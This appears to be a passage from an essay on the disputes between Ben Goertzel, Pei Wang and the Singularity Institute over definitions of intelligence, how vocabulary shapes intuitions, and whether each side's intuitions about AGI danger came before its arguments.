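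The most helpful comment appeared under the first dialogue with Goertzel. The commenter thought that people on LessWrong automatically pictured an AGI as a computer program, while people who thought like Goertzel pictured at least some AGIs as resembling persons. The commenter placed Goertzel's design somewhere in the middle of the range between AIXI and a detailed copy of a human brain, placed the Institute's at AIXI's end or beyond, and advised each side to start from the specific kind of AI the other had in mind. The commenter also pointed out that nobody knew whether machines that approximate AIXI would be intelligent at all. Unlike the question about AIXI itself, this is a question about what a real machine could do.

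Others were less impressed, and one called this account of the LessWrong view a straw man. Another agreed that picturing an AI as human-like makes it seem likely to have human values, but a third replied that picturing a machine as human-like doesn't make it so. That is true, and it applies equally to picturing a machine as AIXI-like. The advice is still sound, because it moves the argument from AGI in general to a particular design, whose behavior people can check.

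Another reader saw the conversation with Wang as partly a clash between rival camps, but looked for the serious claims in it. This reader took Goertzel's main claim to be that the Institute exaggerated how bad it would be to get 95 per cent of the way to a friendly AI. Suppose Goertzel is a month away from launching a design that is 80 per cent friendly, while Yudkowsky has one ready that is 95 per cent friendly and could improve it to 97 per cent in one month and 100 per cent in two. Whether Yudkowsky should launch now depends on what "95 per cent friendly" means. If it means a 95 per cent chance of a fully friendly machine, launching might be the best of some bad options. If it means a machine that certainly has 95 per cent of human values, the answer depends on which 5 per cent is missing. Neither meaning depends on how intelligence is defined.

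Vocabulary also affected whom people believed. A reader who claimed no expertise found Wang far more convincing because his arguments were intuitively clear, while phrases like "manifest convergent instrumental goals" were confusing. Another suspected that Wang seemed clear because his words encourage readers to think of machines as people. Chalmers notes that a word's connotations can matter a great deal even when two parties understand each other perfectly, as with "torture" or "terrorism". Even if the writer doesn't intend it, "education" and "baby AGI" can influence readers by making a machine seem more like a child, and "optimizer" by making it seem more like a missile.

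### Whether the intuitions came first

Each man may have started with a feeling about whether AGI was dangerous and then adopted a definition that suited it. If so, the definitions explain less than they seem to.

In his last message to Muehlhauser, Goertzel described intuition as a puppet-master pulling the strings of reason. People at the Institute, he wrote, shared several strong intuitions and then looked for rational arguments to support them, but the arguments established much less than they intuitively believed. The Scary Idea, for example, became the weaker claim that superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone. He listed "the importance of optimization for intelligence" among these intuitions, so he thought the Institute's conception of intelligence itself rested on intuition.

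He reached the same conclusion about his own confidence in OpenCog, since he could fully defend only the claim that a good outcome seemed plausible. A LessWrong post from that May, *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, discussed his observation that neither side's arguments were as strong as its intuitions.

The order of events supports this reading in two of the three cases. Yudkowsky was urging Goertzel's staff to stop or take more care in 2000, eight years before he wrote the posts behind the Institute's definition. His worry therefore can't have started with those posts, though this doesn't prove that he shaped the definition to fit it. Goertzel had his feeling about the Mickey Mouse goal before he had a theory of intelligence that could explain it, and the fuller account of open-ended intelligence came years later.

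Wang fits the pattern less well. He had settled on his definition by 1995, at least five years before Yudkowsky visited Webmind, so it can't have been a response to the Institute. His definition and his calm about AGI may both have come from his experience of trying to build a mind, but this is speculation. Goertzel is also a partial exception, because he worked for years with a definition close to the Institute's without sharing its fears. If people simply chose definitions to match their feelings about danger, we would expect him to have abandoned it much sooner.

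The origin of these definitions may help us judge how likely either side was to change its mind, but not who was right about AGI, because an argument can be good even if its author wanted the conclusion beforehand. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably destroy humanity. But if it came down to his intuition against somebody else's, he expected to follow his own, because he was "a fairly stubborn maverick kind of guy".
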